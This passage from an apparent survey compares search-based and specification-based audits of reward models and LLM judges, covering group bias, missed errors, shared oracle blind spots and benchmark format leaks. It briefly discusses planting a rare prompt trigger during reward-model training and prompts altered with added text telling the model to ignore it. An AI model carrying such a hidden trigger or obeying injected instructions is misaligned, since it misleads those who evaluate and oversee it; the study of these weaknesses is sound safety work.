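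An auditor can also test each topic separately, but 300 pairs for each of nine biases on 20 topics comes to 54,000 pairs. A search can use fewer because it can drop unpromising candidates early, but it also depends on which topics people choose. Wang and colleagues' 20 topics don't include legal advice, for example, so their search could miss a bias that appears only there.

### Unequal treatment of groups

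Zhou and colleagues found that adding an identity sentence to the better response reversed 15% to 35% of the reward models' correct rankings when the sentence concerned gender, and 18% to 55% when it concerned race. They conclude that reward models have learned discriminatory associations and are more vulnerable to them than prompted judges.

The reversals are concerning, but their cause is uncertain. The statement "I am black" is false and irrelevant when it comes from an AI system, and a reward model might give a lower score to any response with such an odd opening. Comparing the scores for "I am a woman", "I am a man" and "I am left-handed" would show whether the model penalizes one group or odd openings in general.

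Putting the identity in the user's question would be more realistic, but scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable. An auditor would need to score the same two responses under both prompts and check whether the difference between their scores changes.

Searches have had mixed results in finding group bias. Christian and colleagues found very low scores for some identity terms because their ranking of single tokens covered the whole vocabulary. Wang and colleagues found no group bias and Lai and colleagues found almost none, but few of the responses or questions they searched would have mentioned a group.

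### Failure to react to a change that matters

Checking a judge for a list of biases doesn't test whether it notices mistakes. Zhou and colleagues deliberately leave out failures to notice mistakes because they don't count them as biases. An audit needs a different set of properties to find these failures.

*BabelJudge* (2026), a benchmark of LLM judges in several languages, has five changes that make a response worse:

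- cutting off the last sentences
- putting sentences in a different order
- altering numbers
- removing names and other capitalised words
- repeating sentences at the end

Simple text-processing rules make all these changes, so the tests don't need a language model to rewrite the responses. For the last change, a judge that gives both versions the same score has missed the repetition, and one that prefers the longer version may also have a length bias.

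Some properties also need to specify how far a score should move. In *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people and language models rated the quality of 64 items with different errors on a scale from 0 to 100. Colour errors lowered people's scores by about 20 points relative to the study's baseline condition. GPT-4o scored these errors 2 points above its baseline, which was not a significant difference. A test that checks only whether a score falls would pass a judge that deducts one point where people deduct 20.

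Wang and colleagues' search can't find this kind of failure, but other searches sometimes can. REFORM looks for bad responses that outrank good ones, which may happen because the reward model fails to detect a mistake. Lai and colleagues' search also found a failure to detect wrong calculations, which they reported as a "numerical bias". It could find this failure because its questions had known answers.

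### Rare triggers

An audit can test a rare trigger with very few responses, but only if its author has thought of it. A search may find the trigger without anyone having thought of it, if the trigger appears in a sample or the search produces it while varying something else.

Seven of Wang and colleagues' ten biases appeared in no more than 6% of the sampled responses, so their method is not limited to common attributes. But the list includes only biases the method found, so it doesn't show how many rare preferences the search never proposed. Their test with planted biases suggests that recall is lower for rare attributes, at least when the model proposes its first candidates.

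A trigger can also be in the prompt. A reward model might score normally until a question contains a particular name, then give high scores to any response. REFORM, the nine tests of the Skywork model and the search by Wang and colleagues all vary only the response. *reWordBench* alters prompts, for example by encoding them in a simple cipher or adding text and an instruction to ignore it, but its fixed changes would include an unusual name only by chance. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that plants a rare prompt trigger during reward-model training and then compares the two methods.

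### Errors shared with the oracle

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that a GPT-based judge may give high scores to flawed clinical text written by another GPT model, because both models fail to recognise the same mistakes. A search that uses such a judge as its oracle would miss these mistakes.

Shared errors can also affect audits. Zhou and colleagues' filter removed 209 of the 500 length pairs, or 42%. In some of these, the rewriting may have made the worse response better. In others, Gemini 2.5 Pro may have misjudged the pair because of the extra length, and the benchmark would then have lost the pairs that caused this error. People could read a sample of the discarded pairs to find out how often this happened.

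Two models can also share an error because both lack the same information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. It replied that the three passages it had been given did not contain enough information, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three attempts, but it found the error when it also saw the passages.

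Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one collection of claims, their balanced accuracy was 0.57 to 0.59 without the source text and 0.78 to 0.80 with it. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of errors caught and the share of correct statements accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.) Showing the oracle the right material may therefore be the cheapest remedy. The most relevant 11% of the source was enough to catch 98% of the errors found with the full text.

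Extra information won't correct a preference that both models share, such as a preference for confident prose, so the correct verdict has to come from another source. This is easy in an audit if the author chooses cases with known answers, but a search has to obtain a verdict for every new response it generates.

### Errors in the specification

In RewardBench, the source of *reWordBench*'s pairs, the format of a mathematics response unintentionally reveals whether it is correct. In every mathematics pair, the correct response puts the final answer in a box, while the wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. When *reWordBench* swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. Part of some reward models' high accuracy had apparently come from recognising the format.

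JudgeBiasBench has a subtler version of the same weakness. In its seven style tests, the tested attribute is always stronger in the worse response. A reward model that penalizes confident wording or bold type would score very well on these tests, even if it also marked down good responses for having them.

Zhou and colleagues' training experiment suggests that this can happen. They trained a Llama-based reward model on extra examples in which the bias attributes appeared in rejected responses. Its sensitivity rate was 9.3%, compared with 31.2% for a similar model with ordinary training. But the model was right on 83.7% of the changed pairs and only 77.2% of the original ones, so it seems to have used the attributes to identify the worse response rather than ignoring them. The changed pairs weren't simply easier, because the model with ordinary training was right on only 60.0% of them.

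The damage to its general ability was limited, with scores on four other benchmarks changing by between −4.0 and +2.8 percentage points relative to the model with ordinary training. Still, a better test would also add each attribute to the good response, as Zhao and colleagues did when they swapped the notes about their two code samples. A reward model that ignores the attribute would pass both versions, while one that had learned to penalize it would fail when the good response contains it.

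A search of the reward model is unlikely to expose errors like these, because it doesn't use the written test, but a search of the test data might. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for simple patterns that predict the label and found that Markdown headings did so in one part of RewardBench 2. The same approach could plausibly have found the boxed answers. For generated tests, Ludwick and Hsiao's validity checks can catch some mistaken specifications, though the language model that runs them may approve others.

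### Known flaws and unknown flaws

Lai and colleagues' method combines parts of search and specification, since it begins with seven known biases and validates its results on questions with known answers. They describe earlier work as confined to known biases and their own method as a way to discover new ones, which roughly matches the common summary that searches are for unknown flaws and specifications are for known ones.

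Broad properties can catch faults that their authors never imagined, as the print-and-read-back test of Cedar policies did. *reWordBench* provides related evidence from the repair of reward models, where training a model to give paraphrases similar scores also helped it handle other kinds of change. On hard chat questions, those other changes reduced its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 17.1 for a model with standard training. Part of the difference comes from a lower starting point, since accuracy on the unchanged pairs was 70.6% with standard training and 66.4% with paraphrase training. But overall accuracy on the changed pairs still rose, from 54.1% to 57.7%.

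Searches can miss well-known flaws. The search of the Skywork model returned nothing on length, which is probably the most familiar bias. Lists can also do poorly on known kinds of flaws. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) found that a search without hand-written seeds beat a curated list of inputs on 23 of 24 judge and dataset pairs, and the list did better on the remaining pair.

An auditor can know that a kind of bias exists without knowing where a particular model has it, so calling a bias "known" or "unknown" is ambiguous. Authority bias was on Zhou and colleagues' list, but a rate of 3.6% would have given an auditor little reason to investigate it further in the Skywork model. The search found a strong form of it in questions about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues used that finding as the hypothesis for an audit, a broader test of invented details.
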